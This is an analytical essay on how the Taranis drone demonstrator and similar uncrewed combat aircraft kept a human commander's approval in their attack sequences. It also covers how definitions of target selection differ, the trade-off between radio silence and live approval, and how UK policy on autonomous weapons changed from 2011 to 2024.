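Manual mode was a backup for bringing the aircraft home if something went wrong. Wiggall said the team never needed it, which suggests that the other two modes worked well on the flights he was free to discuss. The test pilots did turn it on for 90 seconds to check that it behaved as it had in simulations, but so short a test is little evidence of how well a pilot on the ground could have rescued a damaged aircraft. Manual mode also relied on the operator link, so it would not have helped if that had failed.

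### From a match to a second attack

Wiggall and Garside between them described this attack sequence:

1. The aircraft searches the box for anything that matches criteria set before the flight.
2. When it finds a match, it works out the target's position and sends an image to the ground station.
3. The mission commander examines the image and either validates the target or refuses.
4. If the commander approves, and only then, the aircraft sets up an attack profile, meaning the path it will fly to make the attack.
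5. It carries out a simulated attack.
6. It assesses the damage.
7. It attacks again if that is necessary and authorized, or continues searching.

This is the narrow kind of consent, as in nEUROn's design, but BAE reported having flown the steps together.

The accounts differ on when the approval came. In Wiggall's version, the commander approved the target and the aircraft then planned the attack. According to FlightGlobal's *Taranis goes fully stealthy* (2014), which is based on Garside's briefing, the aircraft generated the attack profile first and submitted it to an operator. A commander who sees only the target can judge whether it is legitimate. Seeing the profile as well would let them object to the direction or timing of the attack, for instance because the bomb would pass over a village.

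The mission commander may have given two approvals. BAE Systems' *Taranis*, a leaflet issued before the flights, said the commander would "both verify targets and authorise simulated weapons release", which would allow one decision before the attack profile and another after it. DARPA's three commands for the X-45A's guided bomb also separated confirming the target from clearing the release. But the leaflet described a plan, and neither Garside nor Wiggall is on record as describing two separate decisions.

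The simulation limited the damage assessment because no bomb had hit anything. The aircraft could practise returning to the target and sending another picture, but it could not demonstrate an ability to tell a destroyed vehicle from an intact one. In war, software that misidentified a wreck as a working launcher would request a second attack from the commander. Wiggall's condition that re-attack be "authorized" kept a person in that decision too, although he did not explain whether the commander had to examine a new image.

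It is also unclear how hard the search was. FlightGlobal says the aircraft detected its target with "representative sensors", which could mean anything from the sensors planned for an operational aircraft to test equipment standing in for them. Wiggall's two examples also differ in difficulty. An aircraft shelter is a building, so a commander can compare its image with older photographs and a map. A vehicle may have arrived that morning, leaving the commander little besides the image to judge it by. BAE did not publish the criteria or the number of false matches, or say whether a commander ever refused one.

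### The crew in the ground station

Neil Dawson, the chief test pilot, described the ground station as "crowded". Eleven people worked there:

- the mission commander
- the pilot
- two operators, one for the aircraft's systems and one for its sensor
- an engineer for the flight tests
- an officer responsible for safety on the range
- five specialists, for propulsion, flight control, air data, fuel and hydraulics

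Several of these jobs existed only because the aircraft was experimental, and an operational crew would be much smaller. With so many people watching the aircraft's systems, the mission commander could concentrate on the target when asked for approval, whereas the lieutenant whom DARPA's Gary Graham imagined in 2004 would have been managing 10 to 15 aircraft at once. The Taranis crew also rehearsed each mission plan with the ground station connected to the real aircraft on the ground, so a commander probably knew roughly when a request for approval would come.

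Dawson called the first flights "almost an anti-climax" because they were so like the simulations. That is reassuring about the flying, but in the flights BAE described, nobody tested how a commander who was surprised, overloaded or under attack would handle the approval step.

### Official statements from 2010 to 2014

Before the engineers' lecture, most public information about Taranis came from short official statements. When the UK Ministry of Defence unveiled the aircraft in 2010, it promised that any such system that entered service would be under the control of military crews "at all times", but this did not describe how the tests were controlled. Burt quotes Lord Drayson, a former defence procurement minister, as saying that Taranis would have "almost no need for operator input", which made it sound more independent.

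In a Commons debate in June 2013, two months before Taranis first flew, an MP described it as a prototype that could "search for, identify and locate" enemies, according to Parallel Parliament (2013), a site that republishes parliamentary records.

In February 2014 the UK Ministry of Defence reported on the first flights, made in 2013. It described a system that could carry out strikes "under the control of a human operator", and in the same statement credited BAE and QinetiQ with the "full autonomy elements". The ministry did not explain the two phrases, which are compatible if the second refers to navigation and search. The Independent's *The Few become none* reported a boast by the designers that Taranis could search for and destroy targets without human intervention. Neither the ministry nor BAE, in its published material, said that Taranis could attack without human intervention.

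Tom Watson's question of April 2014 about autonomous identification and strikes was therefore reasonable. According to UKPOL, Philip Dunne's answer assured him that trained military personnel would always be "involved in the command and control" of uncrewed aircraft. This is a weaker condition than requiring them to approve each attack. An officer who sends an aircraft to a search area with a list of permitted targets is involved in its command, even if nobody looks at the targets it finds.

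On 6 November 2014, a member of the public used the Freedom of Information Act to ask whether the Taranis tests had included "the autonomous detection, selection or engagement of targets". The Ministry of Defence (2014) replied on 1 December, confirming that it had tested automatic detection but saying that it had not tested autonomous selection or engagement, "as these would contravene MOD policy".

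The 2014 reply covers only the tests up to that date. BAE completed a third phase of flights in August 2015, which the ministry did not authorize the three lecturers to discuss. Nothing suggests that the third phase dropped the approval step, but there is no comparable public statement about that phase.

### Whether matching counts as selection

The reply is consistent with the engineers' account of engagement, in which Taranis attacked only after the commander approved. It is harder to reconcile with their account of target selection, in which software compared sensor data with set criteria and picked out the matches.

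Suppose the search box contains 20 vehicles and the criteria describe a missile launcher. The software finds three matches and sends images of them to the commander, who approves one. The software has ruled out 17 vehicles that no person examined, and the commander has ruled out two more. A vehicle can be attacked only if the software matches it and the commander approves it.

Definitions of selection differ over which of these steps they include. *The UK's Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons* (2021), a briefing from the UN-supporting British charity UNA-UK, explains "select" as "search for or detect, identify, track". *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), names identifying and attacking targets as the critical functions, although the ICRC's own definition, quoted by Burt, covers weapons that "select and attack". British policy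 wording from 2022, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), describes weapons that "identify, select and attack", which makes selection a separate step from identification. Under the Pentagon's definitions, reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups "that have been selected by an operator".

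| Definition | Who selects in the example | Did Taranis test autonomous selection? |
|---|---|---|
| UNA-UK | The software, three times | Yes |
| ICRC | The software, if identifying a target means selecting it | Probably |
| British wording, 2022 | The commander, after the software has identified three candidates | No |
| Pentagon | The commander, by approving one vehicle | No |

The ministry's reply is accurate under the last two definitions. Under UNA-UK's definition, the reply contradicts itself, because that definition includes detection in selection and the ministry admitted testing detection.

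The choice among these definitions makes little difference to whether Taranis was an autonomous weapon, because they all describe weapons that select and engage targets without a person, and Taranis needed a person's approval before engaging. According to Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, a Foreign Office minister agreed in Parliament that fully autonomous weapons can be defined as those which select and engage targets "without further human intervention". The commander's validation was a further intervention, whether a person or the aircraft selected the target.

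The choice of meaning matters more for the ministry's reply, which ruled out autonomous selection "and/or" engagement. Under that wording, selection alone would breach policy, so if "selection" is read broadly, the Taranis tests broke the ministry's rules. The ministry presumably used the narrow meaning.

The narrow meaning seems better here, because software that proposes a target to a person who can refuse has not decided what will be attacked. But "detection" understates what the engineers described. Deciding that an object matches the criteria for a vehicle or a shelter is recognition, which the nEUROn engineers listed separately from detection. The ministry was asked only about detection, selection and engagement, and its answer left out recognition.

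The Pentagon's phrase "specific target groups" could narrow what counts as an autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how the department interprets the phrase. If a group could be defined by description, an operator might count as having selected the targets when the planners set the criteria, before the aircraft had found anything. On that reading, removing the commander's in-flight approval would not necessarily make the weapon autonomous.

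The ministry's reply referred the questioner to a 2011 doctrine note, which reserved the term "autonomous" for systems with a human level of understanding, as Drone Wars UK's *New MoD document recognises legal, ethical and moral issues* reports. By that standard, Taranis could not have selected targets autonomously, even if it had attacked without human approval. This may be why the ministry confirmed "automatic" detection when asked about "autonomous" detection. Its denial of autonomous selection is more informative if it was using the word in the ordinary sense, as BAE did when it named the flight mode.

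### The dispute of June 2016

A month after the engineers' lecture, BAE briefed selected journalists on its drone projects. On 10 June 2016 the Sun, the Times and the Daily Express reported that the new drone would be able to attack targets on its own. According to *Defence in the Media* (2016), the Ministry of Defence's daily summary of press coverage, the reports said that British rules of engagement did not let drones attack without human approval, but that the capability would be included in case the rules changed.

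Burt identifies the main speaker as Clive Marrison, BAE's programme manager for Taranis. Marrison told the Express that the rules were "highly likely" to keep requiring a person to decide on targets, but that "the Rules of Engagement could change". Drone Wars UK's *BAE Systems pushing ahead with autonomous drone targeting* quotes the Times as reporting that BAE was working on the basis that "an autonomous strike capability could be required in the future".

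A ministry spokesperson replied that Britain did not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and had "no intention of developing or acquiring them". The spokesperson said its weapons would always be under human control, as "an absolute guarantee" of oversight, authority and accountability.

Marrison was talking about what a future aircraft might be technically able to do, while the ministry was talking about what Britain intended to own and how it would use it. The spokesperson did not deny that BAE was preparing for a change in the rules. The ministry's denial also did not cover Taranis, which was an unarmed demonstrator and not a weapon system in service.

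The remark was controversial because Marrison placed the human decision in the rules of engagement, which a government can change much faster than it can redesign an aircraft. If only those rules require a person's approval, the aircraft could be ready to operate without it long before anyone debates the change.

BAE had publicly described this flexibility before assembly began in 2008. In AFCEA's *Cyberjet Prepares For Smart Soaring*, BAE's project director, Christopher Allam, said that Taranis would have "variable autonomy", with closer human control at some points in a mission than at others. After finding a target, the system would interact with the operator at a level the operator had chosen. Allam's plan still required approval before an attack. But in a system built this way, the request for approval is one of many software steps, and an engineer could remove it without changing the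 aircraft's shape, sensor or bomb bay.

The briefing is limited evidence, consisting of one executive's remark and a newspaper's paraphrase, and Marrison himself thought the rules were unlikely to change. No published account describes a Taranis test without the approval step. In BAE's display of a future mission at the Farnborough air show that July, a commander still granted permission to engage.

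### Criticism from Article 36 and Drone Wars UK

Two months before the briefing, Article 36 criticised the programme in *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (April 2016), writing that Taranis had been testing autonomous capabilities "including target location and engagement" and that this cast doubt on Britain's assurances. The claim about target location agrees with the ministry's 2014 reply, but the claim about engagement contradicts it unless "engagement" means flying the attack after a person has approved it, which the engineers did describe.

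The group's broader complaint was that the government promised human control without explaining what would count as control, and defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that near-term systems fell outside the definition. It wanted "meaningful human control over every individual attack". The Taranis sequence arguably came close to this, since a commander validated each target. Whether that control was meaningful depends on details BAE has not published, such as the quality of the image and the time the commander had. The criticism is therefore stronger on policy, because nothing the government had said publicly would oblige a successor to Taranis to keep the sequence BAE tested.

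Drone Wars UK objected to the technology itself. In *BAE Systems joins the drones PR push with media briefing on Taranis* (February 2014), the group acknowledged that BAE and the ministry insisted on a person in the loop but called the aircraft "undeniably one more step towards autonomous weaponry". Its director, Chris Cole, argued that stealthy, autonomous drones built for armed strikes would make the world more dangerous.

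Burt developed the case in 2018. He called Taranis the culmination of more than a decade's work on technology that a future lethal autonomous drone could use, and wrote that it "appears to have the capacity to identify and attack targets autonomously". For the second claim he relied on Marrison's comment about the rules of engagement. This is weak support, because a company can prepare for a capability it hasn't built. In Burt's own summary of Wiggall's interview and BAE's leaflet, the mission command verifies targets. The first claim has much better support. An aircraft that attacked without approval would need to search an area, recognise a target, avoid defences and plan an attack. BAE reported that Taranis had searched for a target, found it and planned an attack during flights, and its engineers tested whether the aircraft would steer around simulated threats.

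BAE and the ministry could answer that an aircraft needs the same abilities to bring a good target to a commander's attention, and that the programme tested the commander's role as well as those abilities. When Burt's study appeared, a ministry spokesman told The Register (2018) that the ministry had no intent to develop the kind of weapons he feared. Burt, however, was asking for a binding commitment never to use fully autonomous weapons, and for a British definition of them in line with other countries'.

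## How the approval step fitted with radio silence and lost links

The mission commander of Taranis looked at a picture of each target before approving an attack. The aircraft had to send that picture by radio, and a stealthy aircraft has the most reason to avoid transmitting when it is close to an enemy. None of the four programmes has published an account of a flight in which a person approved an attack while the aircraft was limiting its transmissions. The clearest public explanation of how this might work comes from a 2016 BAE Systems display about a future aircraft.

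### What each test required of the radio

The table lists the best-documented approvals in the four programmes. "Down" means from the aircraft to the people controlling it, and "up" means the reverse.

| Test | Who approved | What had to be transmitted | Radio conditions | Weapon released? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-45A, April 2004 | Ground operator | Three commands up; no picture mentioned | Navy range at China Lake; no limits on the link mentioned | Yes, an inert guided bomb | DARPA |
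| X-45A, August 2005 | Pilot on the ground | Plan down; approval of the plan, then of the attack, up | Test range near Edwards; no limits on the link mentioned | No, simulated | Boeing |
| X-47B, July 2013 | Landing signal officer, for landing only | Consent to land, up | Working link to a friendly ship close by | No, unarmed | Tucker |
| nEUROn, 2015 | Ground station operator, according to the design | Target image down; confirmation and firing authorization up | Test ranges in Italy and Sweden; no details of the link | Yes, an inert bomb in Sweden | Dassault Aviation for the design, Aviation Week for the release |
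| Taranis, 2013–14 | Mission commander | Target image down; approval up | Line-of-sight link, few other signals at Woomera | No, simulated | AINonline |

No published test combined emissions control, a target search and human authorization to release a weapon. Taranis came closest in its second phase, when it flew in what AIN called "fully stealth mode", searched for a target and sought approval before a simulated attack. Its antennas were low observable by then, but BAE has not said how often Taranis transmitted during the search.

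The public record may be incomplete. The Ministry of Defence did not let BAE's lecturers discuss the third phase of Taranis flights, and a government would have good reason to keep secret a successful test of emissions control.

Descriptions of nEUROn by SAE and Aviation Week also use the phrase "stealth mode" without defining it. According to SAE, the aircraft recognizes a target in stealth mode and can then ask the ground commander for approval. Aviation Week uses the phrase for the weapon release that follows. The aircraft could search in infrared with its radio off, but it would have to transmit to request approval.

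The phrase probably refers to radar and heat. Leonardo's *Full success for the Neuron flight test campaign at Decimomannu* reports that the 12 Italian flights checked the aircraft's radar cross-section and infrared signature against radars on the ground and a Eurofighter Typhoon. Dassault Aviation lists the same two measures among the goals achieved. A test of emissions control would also have needed receivers to detect nEUROn's radio transmissions, and neither company mentions any.

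### BAE's scenario at Farnborough in 2016

BAE's display at the Farnborough air show followed an uncrewed combat aircraft through an attack on air defences. Three screens showed the tactical situation, a map and the state of the aircraft, including its fuel and weapons. AINonline described the mission after a preview by Drew Steele, a BAE executive who worked on requirements for future aircraft:

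1. The aircraft takes off and steers clear of other air traffic by itself.
2. It sends the ground station a burst transmission of status data.
3. It refuels from a crewed tanker, flying the manoeuvre autonomously.
4. It goes silent and detects some surface-to-air missile sites.
5. It compares their positions with earlier data from an AWACS radar aircraft, received over the Link 16 network.
6. It renews contact with the ground station, where the mission commander reviews the target and grants permission to attack.
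7. It strikes the missile sites, which should clear the way for crewed Typhoons with heavier weapons.

The aircraft sends its status report before refuelling, when it is presumably still far from enemy receivers. AINonline describes only this transmission as a burst. It does not say how much data the second, more important contact would involve or how long the commander would have to decide.

The aircraft could send a picture, then stop transmitting and listen for the reply while the commander decided. A compressed camera image takes a little over a second to send at Link 16 speeds, so most of the delay would come from waiting for the commander.

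The AWACS data might shorten the contact further. If the commander already had a report of a missile site at the same place, coordinates from the aircraft might be enough to confirm it. If the site had moved, or the AWACS crew had never seen it, the commander would want a picture, so the aircraft would transmit longest when the target was most doubtful.

The silent phase is hard to reconcile with the UK Ministry of Defence's promise in 2010 that ground crews would control any such aircraft "at all times". An aircraft that listens without transmitting could still receive an order to come home, but the crew would not know whether the order had arrived. The promise holds during this phase only if "control" includes limits that people set before the flight.

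Steele presented the scenarios as open to debate and asked, among other things, whether the commander of the Typhoon formation might take control of the uncrewed aircraft. This would help with emissions control, because a nearby pilot can receive a much weaker signal. With the same antennas and data rate, a link over 50 km needs 1/64 of the power of a link over 400 km. But the pilot would have to judge a picture while flying a fighter in a dangerous area.

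Boeing had tested part of this idea with the X-45A. In *‘Line of Sight’ test brings out tactical side of X-45A*, Davis describes a flight on 27 January 2005 in which the main pilot handed both aircraft to a second pilot, who represented someone in the threat area. The second pilot was to direct one aircraft to take radar images and then hand both back. The second pilot sat only 100 feet from the main ground station, so the test covered the handover procedure but not the advantage of a shorter link.

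AINonline estimated that it would probably be another 15 years before anyone actually flew the Farnborough scenarios. The scenarios are evidence of what BAE was proposing for a later aircraft, not of what Taranis had done.

### Contact at the decision or consent beforehand

The J-UCAS managers had described a similar plan in 2004, when Francis told Military & Aerospace Electronics that their aircraft might work on its own "until authorization of the use of force is required". The 1998 *System Capability Document* describes the other approach, in which an aircraft with prior consent could engage pop-up threats without further approval.

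An aircraft that asks for approval just before it attacks gives up its concealment, because it has to transmit near the target and its defenders, shortly before it opens its weapon bay. Prior consent lets it stay silent, but then nobody checks the target at the time of the attack. Francis described this risk to AFCEA, saying that keeping the final decision with people stops an adversary from being able to "move his target or to drive a school bus next to it".

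The choice is partly about timing, because a crew could also make contact some time before the attack. As an illustration, suppose that the aircraft flies at 210 metres a second and a missile launcher can drive at 40 km an hour.

| Time from picture to release | Distance the aircraft could have flown | Distance the launcher could have driven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 13 km | 0.7 km |
| 10 minutes | 126 km | 7 km |
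| 1 hour | 756 km | 40 km |

A defender who locates the source of the aircraft's transmission has to search a circle around that point. After ten minutes the circle covers 100 times the area it did after one minute, so early contact is much safer for the aircraft. But in those ten minutes the launcher may have moved 7 km from where the commander saw it. Both columns are upper limits, because the aircraft is probably heading for the target, which narrows the search, and a launcher crew needs time to pack up before moving.

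Early consent gives up much less when the target is a bridge or a bunker, which will still be there an hour later, although the people there may have changed. The dilemma is sharpest for mobile air defences, which were the X-45 programme's main targets and among those in BAE's display.

When a pop-up threat has already found the aircraft, transmitting reveals little more, but there may be no time for an approval. A missile travelling at one kilometre a second covers 50 km in 50 seconds. In that time the aircraft would have to send a picture, and a person would have to judge it and reply. This is the best argument for prior consent, and it explains why DARPA and the Air Force mentioned self-defence in the same sentence. This case also depends most on the software's ability to recognize a hostile radar, which the X-45A tests did not measure.

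Giving up the approval step would not have made the aircraft silent either. The US National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) describes a concept in which three uncrewed aircraft locate an air defence radar together. They have to share measurements to compare when its signal reaches each of them and at what frequency. Two pairs then attack. In each pair, one aircraft makes a radar image to fix the target's position, the other drops the weapon, and the first makes another image to check the damage.

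In that concept the aircraft exchange data throughout the attack, and some also use radar, which an enemy can detect. The X-45As did something similar in August 2005, when they worked out between them which was better placed to attack. Links between aircraft can be short and narrow, so they are easier to hide than a link to a distant ground station. But an emissions control plan would have had to cover these links as well as the approval.

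### When the link fails

The ground crew receives nothing from the aircraft during either radio silence or a lost link. A silent mission therefore needs a rule for telling them apart, such as a set time for the next contact. AINonline does not mention such a rule in its account of the Farnborough scenario.

In the *System Capability Document*, DARPA and the Air Force asked for software aboard the aircraft that could respond to a lost link by itself, and a basic "survival mode" for temporary losses. When the mission's options went beyond "pre-authorized parameters", the aircraft had to plan its own way back to base. They also required a means of destroying the aircraft, from the ground or by its own software, so that it could not become a hazard or enter prohibited airspace.

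Under these rules, losing the link did not automatically end the mission. An aircraft that already had consent to attack could presumably have carried on, since the attack was within its limits, but one without consent would have had no authority to attack.

The link could fail after a person had approved a target but before the aircraft released the weapon. The two agencies did not specify whether the approval would then lapse.

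The X-47B's software treated a lack of consent to land as a refusal, and Taranis followed the same principle for attacks. This default is safer for people on the ground, but it also means an enemy could stop an attack just by jamming the link.

Taranis could lose its link through its own manoeuvres as well as through enemy action, because its body could block, or "blank", the line-of-sight signal. In a steep turn, for example, a wing can come between an antenna and the ground station. The test team could plan for this because it knew the route in advance. In combat, a sudden turn away from a missile site could break the link just as the commander was trying to judge a picture of that site. BAE has not said whether Taranis ever lost the signal or, if it did, how the aircraft responded.

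More is public about nEUROn. In 2014, engineers from Dassault Aviation and its partners listed "loss of data links", along with holding patterns and recovery procedures, among the situations the aircraft handled by itself. Saab supplied software to keep the aircraft inside its permitted airspace, which was surrounded by a buffer zone, and Dassault prepared contingency routes. The team also set aside an unpopulated area where the aircraft could crash. These precautions made sense because the first flights were from Istres, in a populated part of France. They deal with getting the aircraft down safely, but the engineers did not explain what would happen to an attack in progress.

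The Navy prepared similar procedures for the X-47B but did not plan to break contact. USNI News' *Navy Restarts X-47B Carrier Testing* (2013) reports that a communications malfunction aboard the USS *Theodore Roosevelt* that November left the controllers unable to raise the throttle past idle. A simple lost-link rule does not easily cover such a fault, because the operators still had some control of the aircraft but not enough to fly it.

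A rule to return to base also assumes that the aircraft can find the base. A carrier travelling at 30 knots moves 60 nautical miles in two hours, and it may have switched off its radios to hide. The Navy has raised this problem for the MQ-25, its unarmed tanker. Dave Bujold, Boeing's programme director, said in *Boeing conducts first manned-unmanned teaming event with MQ-25 tanker* (2021) that the carrier would sometimes shut down its radios and move, and the aircraft "can't just say: 'I have to go home'". Boeing was still working on a solution. A strike aircraft would face the same problem on its way back from an attack.

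### What the test settings left out

Every flight took place in airspace controlled by the programme's own side, and the X-47B's link ran to a cooperating ship. Taranis flew in a quiet radio environment at Woomera, so its link was not tested against jamming. The nEUROn partners built their ground station for a "demanding" electromagnetic environment, according to the 2014 presentation, but reported no flight that tested it in one. No one has described an exercise in which an opposing team tried to locate any of the four aircraft by its radio signals.

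Distance was another limit. The X-45C's planned combat radius was about 2,200 km, while the National Research Council gives a line-of-sight range of 200 km for the Common Data Link. An aircraft at the far end of its mission would therefore need a satellite or a relay aircraft to send a picture home, and the relay might be vulnerable.

The X-45A team did control an aircraft from beyond line of sight. On 9 December 2004 a pilot in Seattle, nearly 900 miles from Edwards, took over an X-45A and sent it four changes of speed and altitude, which it carried out (Davis also describes this flight). Short commands like these are easier to send than a target picture, and the account does not mention the aircraft sending one back. The aircraft was over friendly territory throughout.

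The Pentagon had planned a more realistic trial, the operational assessment of the J-UCAS aircraft. Waugh said it would cover the full range of missions, including attacks on air defences, and that his team would look for new tactics. This would have been a good chance to test a silent approach followed by a request for approval, but the programme ended before the assessment began.

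## British policy after Taranis

A British successor to Taranis could attack a newly found target during radio silence only if the government counted consent given in advance as human control. Ministers have promised human control since before Taranis flew, but what they say it requires has changed.

### The 2011 definition of autonomy

In its 2014 reply about the Taranis tests, the Ministry of Defence pointed to a doctrine note it had issued in March 2011, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The note used "automated" in its usual sense of predictably following fixed rules. It defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher level intent and direction" and choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight.

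The drafters' explanation made the standard stricter still, requiring an autonomous aircraft to be in effect self-aware and to understand its situation as well as a person does. Any aircraft that demonstrably followed rules, however complex, was only automated. The drafters concluded that no uncrewed aircraft in service or in development was autonomous. That included Taranis, which the same ministry had unveiled as autonomous less than nine months earlier.

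Under the British definition, Taranis would have counted as automated even if it had not needed the mission commander's approval to attack, because it would have matched and attacked targets by following rules, without understanding why they were to be destroyed. The definition is based on how well a machine understands its orders, while most critics of such weapons care about whether a person decided on the attack.

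The drafters made the distinction because they placed legal responsibility on the last person to authorize a specific activity, and that person can answer for an aircraft only if its behaviour is predictable. But even if the matching software follows fixed rules, a commander who knows exactly how it works may be unable to foresee which vehicle it will pick out.

They also described an aircraft that searches an area for one type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, much as Taranis did about three years later. They wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let such an aircraft fire without human approval. They thought this would be legal if the system could properly weigh military necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality.

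They expected that condition to be very hard to meet in practice. Distinguishing civilians from fighters and judging whether harm was proportionate would probably require artificial intelligence, which most forecasts then put five to fifteen years away. They made an exception for easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings, where some autonomous operation was "probably achievable now". One of their examples was data from ALARM, a British missile that homed in on radar transmissions. A radar that is switched on is among the easiest mobile targets to recognize, but a parked launcher with its radar off is much harder to identify.

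The note also said that on long missions in complicated settings, the responsible person would have to keep some supervision, so an armed aircraft would need a two-way radio link. A footnote added that the link might not need to be continuous. That would allow the pattern in BAE's 2016 Farnborough display, in which the aircraft goes radio silent and then makes contact for approval.

### Ministers' promises, 2013 to 2017

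On 26 March 2013, less than five months before Taranis first flew, the defence minister Lord Astor of Hever told the House of Lords that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and probably would not for many years, if at all (Hansard, *Armed Forces*, 2013). He compared an automatic system to a car's gearbox, which changes gear at a certain speed every time. He said the ministry had no intention of developing systems that operated without human intervention, and stressed that weapons would "always" be under human control.

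Astor had also said that a few naval defensive systems could run in automatic mode, with naval personnel setting the limits. His term "human control" therefore already covered weapons that fire without anyone approving each shot.

Astor's most concrete statement came in a written answer, which Parallel Parliament dates to 17 November 2014 and Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control* reproduces in full. He said that in British operations a person assessed every target and authorized every weapon release. The Taranis sequence fits this well. He made an exception for a small number of defensive systems such as Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that shoots down incoming missiles. These found their own targets, though he said that a person still had to authorize release. Phalanx leaves no time to approve each shot, so a person presumably gave this authorization in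 advance by switching on the automatic mode. The answer described current practice and did not commit the government to keeping it.

In August 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence replaced the 2011 note with Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The new publication kept the old definitions almost word for word and described fully autonomous weapons as machines able to understand higher-level intent and decide on a course of action without human oversight. It explained that the wording mattered because British policy on autonomous weapons depended on these terms. It kept the example of an aircraft that searches and reports to a supervisor, as well as the two-way link and its footnote, but dropped the remark about the small technical step.

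The new doctrine promised human control as an "absolute guarantee", the phrase the ministry's spokesperson had used in the dispute of June 2016. Its next sentence explained that weapons might operate in automatic modes, but that a person would always help to set the limits within which they worked. An aircraft that attacked any vehicle matching certain criteria within a certain area could arguably satisfy this promise, provided that a person had chosen the criteria and the area.

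Critics focused on the definition. In *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, Article 36 called it narrow and futuristic, and argued that it left developers free to build systems in which computers repeatedly choose targets. According to Johnston (2018), in *UK Government is at risk of "stumbling into dangerous territory"*, a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence warned in April 2018 that the government could stumble "through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a later Lords committee that the definition's threshold might be unattainable and that many other states defined such weapons differently. The objection is strong, because a promise not to develop machines that nobody knows how to build rules out very little.

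### Human involvement without live supervision

In June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence took a different approach in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. This could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operational parameters beforehand.

The 2022 policy called weapons unacceptable if they identified, selected and attacked targets without appropriate human involvement, whereas the earlier test was how much the machine understood. The ministry still said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. A version of Taranis with no approval step would have fallen outside the 2017 definition, but it would clearly need human involvement under the 2022 policy, which in this respect covers more.

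It is also more permissive about how people exercise control. The ministry wrote that always requiring real-time supervision could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". It gave the example that a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons might need defences that fire faster than a person can react.

The ministry's ethics panel of outside experts and officials included an engineering fellow from BAE Systems and the managing director of Article 36. The panel advised on the general principles, but the ministry stated that the panel had no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

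The Bishop of Oxford, a member of the House of Lords, asked when the government would regard live supervision as a constraint and sought an assurance that weapons would remain under human supervision at the point of any decision to take a life. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022) reproduces the answer that the defence minister Baroness Goldie gave on 5 September 2022. She did not give the assurance, but repeated the hypersonic example and the position that setting parameters could be enough, and said that the government must clearly establish human responsibility in all cases.

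This answer was more candid than Astor's "always", because it accepted that a person might not be supervising when the weapon fired. But the example covers only an easy case, since a missile diving at a warship is plainly hostile and shooting it down over open sea endangers few bystanders. Goldie did not say whether the same reasoning would apply to an aircraft searching for vehicles on land.

### The policy applied to a silent aircraft

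The government's main statements have different implications for whether an aircraft that has stopped transmitting could attack without first making contact.

| Statement | What it required or described | Could the silent aircraft attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine note, 2011 | No plans for weapons without human intervention in the chain of command | Unclear, since prior consent might count as intervention |
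| Astor's answer, 2014 | A person assesses every target and authorizes every release | Only a target that a person had already assessed |
| Joint doctrine, 2017 | Human control at all times, with a person setting the limits of automatic modes | Arguably, in an automatic mode |
| *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, 2022 | Live supervision, or control through parameters | Yes, if the context made this appropriate |

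The 2022 policy would therefore permit, at least in principle, an attack on a class of targets by prior consent. Live supervision is too slow for a ship's defences and would require a stealthy aircraft to transmit near an enemy, so the argument from performance also extends easily to the aircraft.

It is much harder to say how tight the parameters must be. Suppose one commander authorizes attacks on transmitting radars of a known type within a square five kilometres on a side, for ten minutes. Another authorizes attacks on anything resembling a missile launcher within the 30-by-60-mile area that the X-45As used in August 2005, for two hours. The second authorization covers more than 180 times the area for 12 times as long, and it relies on recognizing vehicles by their shape instead of by a radar signal. Both commanders have exercised control by setting parameters, and the ministry gave no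 figure or rule that would distinguish the two cases.

The ministry's 2022 policy also leaves open whether consent should lapse if the aircraft loses its link, whether the crew must be able to recall it, and whether the danger of transmitting is a good enough reason to dispense with live supervision. It has no counterpart to the two-way link in the 2011 and 2017 doctrine. The ministry has since withdrawn the 2017 publication and replaced it with a general doctrine on air power.

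The ministry's ethical principles still require clear responsibility before any deployment and systems that are "demonstrably reliable". The second requirement might limit silent attacks more effectively than the first, because a commander who relies on recognition software needs evidence of how often it is wrong. None of the published results from Taranis or nEUROn provide that evidence.

### The Lords committee and the government's reply

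A second House of Lords committee spent ten months studying AI in weapons and reported in December 2023. According to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), the committee found that the ministry's aim to be ambitious, safe and responsible "has not lived up to reality". It also criticized the ministry's record on transparency.

The committee wanted the government to adopt two definitions. A fully autonomous weapon, once switched on, could find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by its operator. A partially autonomous weapon would have some autonomy in critical functions such as identification or engagement. Taranis carried no weapons, but an armed aircraft using Taranis's sequence would be partially autonomous. If the commander's approval were removed from the sequence, the aircraft would be fully autonomous, a distinction the 2011 wording missed.

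In February 2024 the government refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapon systems. Its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) argued that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It also objected that a definition based on what a system can do might include systems that never behave autonomously in practice, because of their "underlying system potential".

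The second objection applies to the aircraft that BAE's Clive Marrison discussed in June 2016, which would be technically able to attack alone, though the rules of engagement would forbid it. The committee's wording would count that aircraft as fully autonomous because the test is what the aircraft can do. The government could have proposed a definition based on how forces use a weapon, but it declined to adopt any official definition "at this time". Without one, it is hard for outsiders to check the government's promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons.

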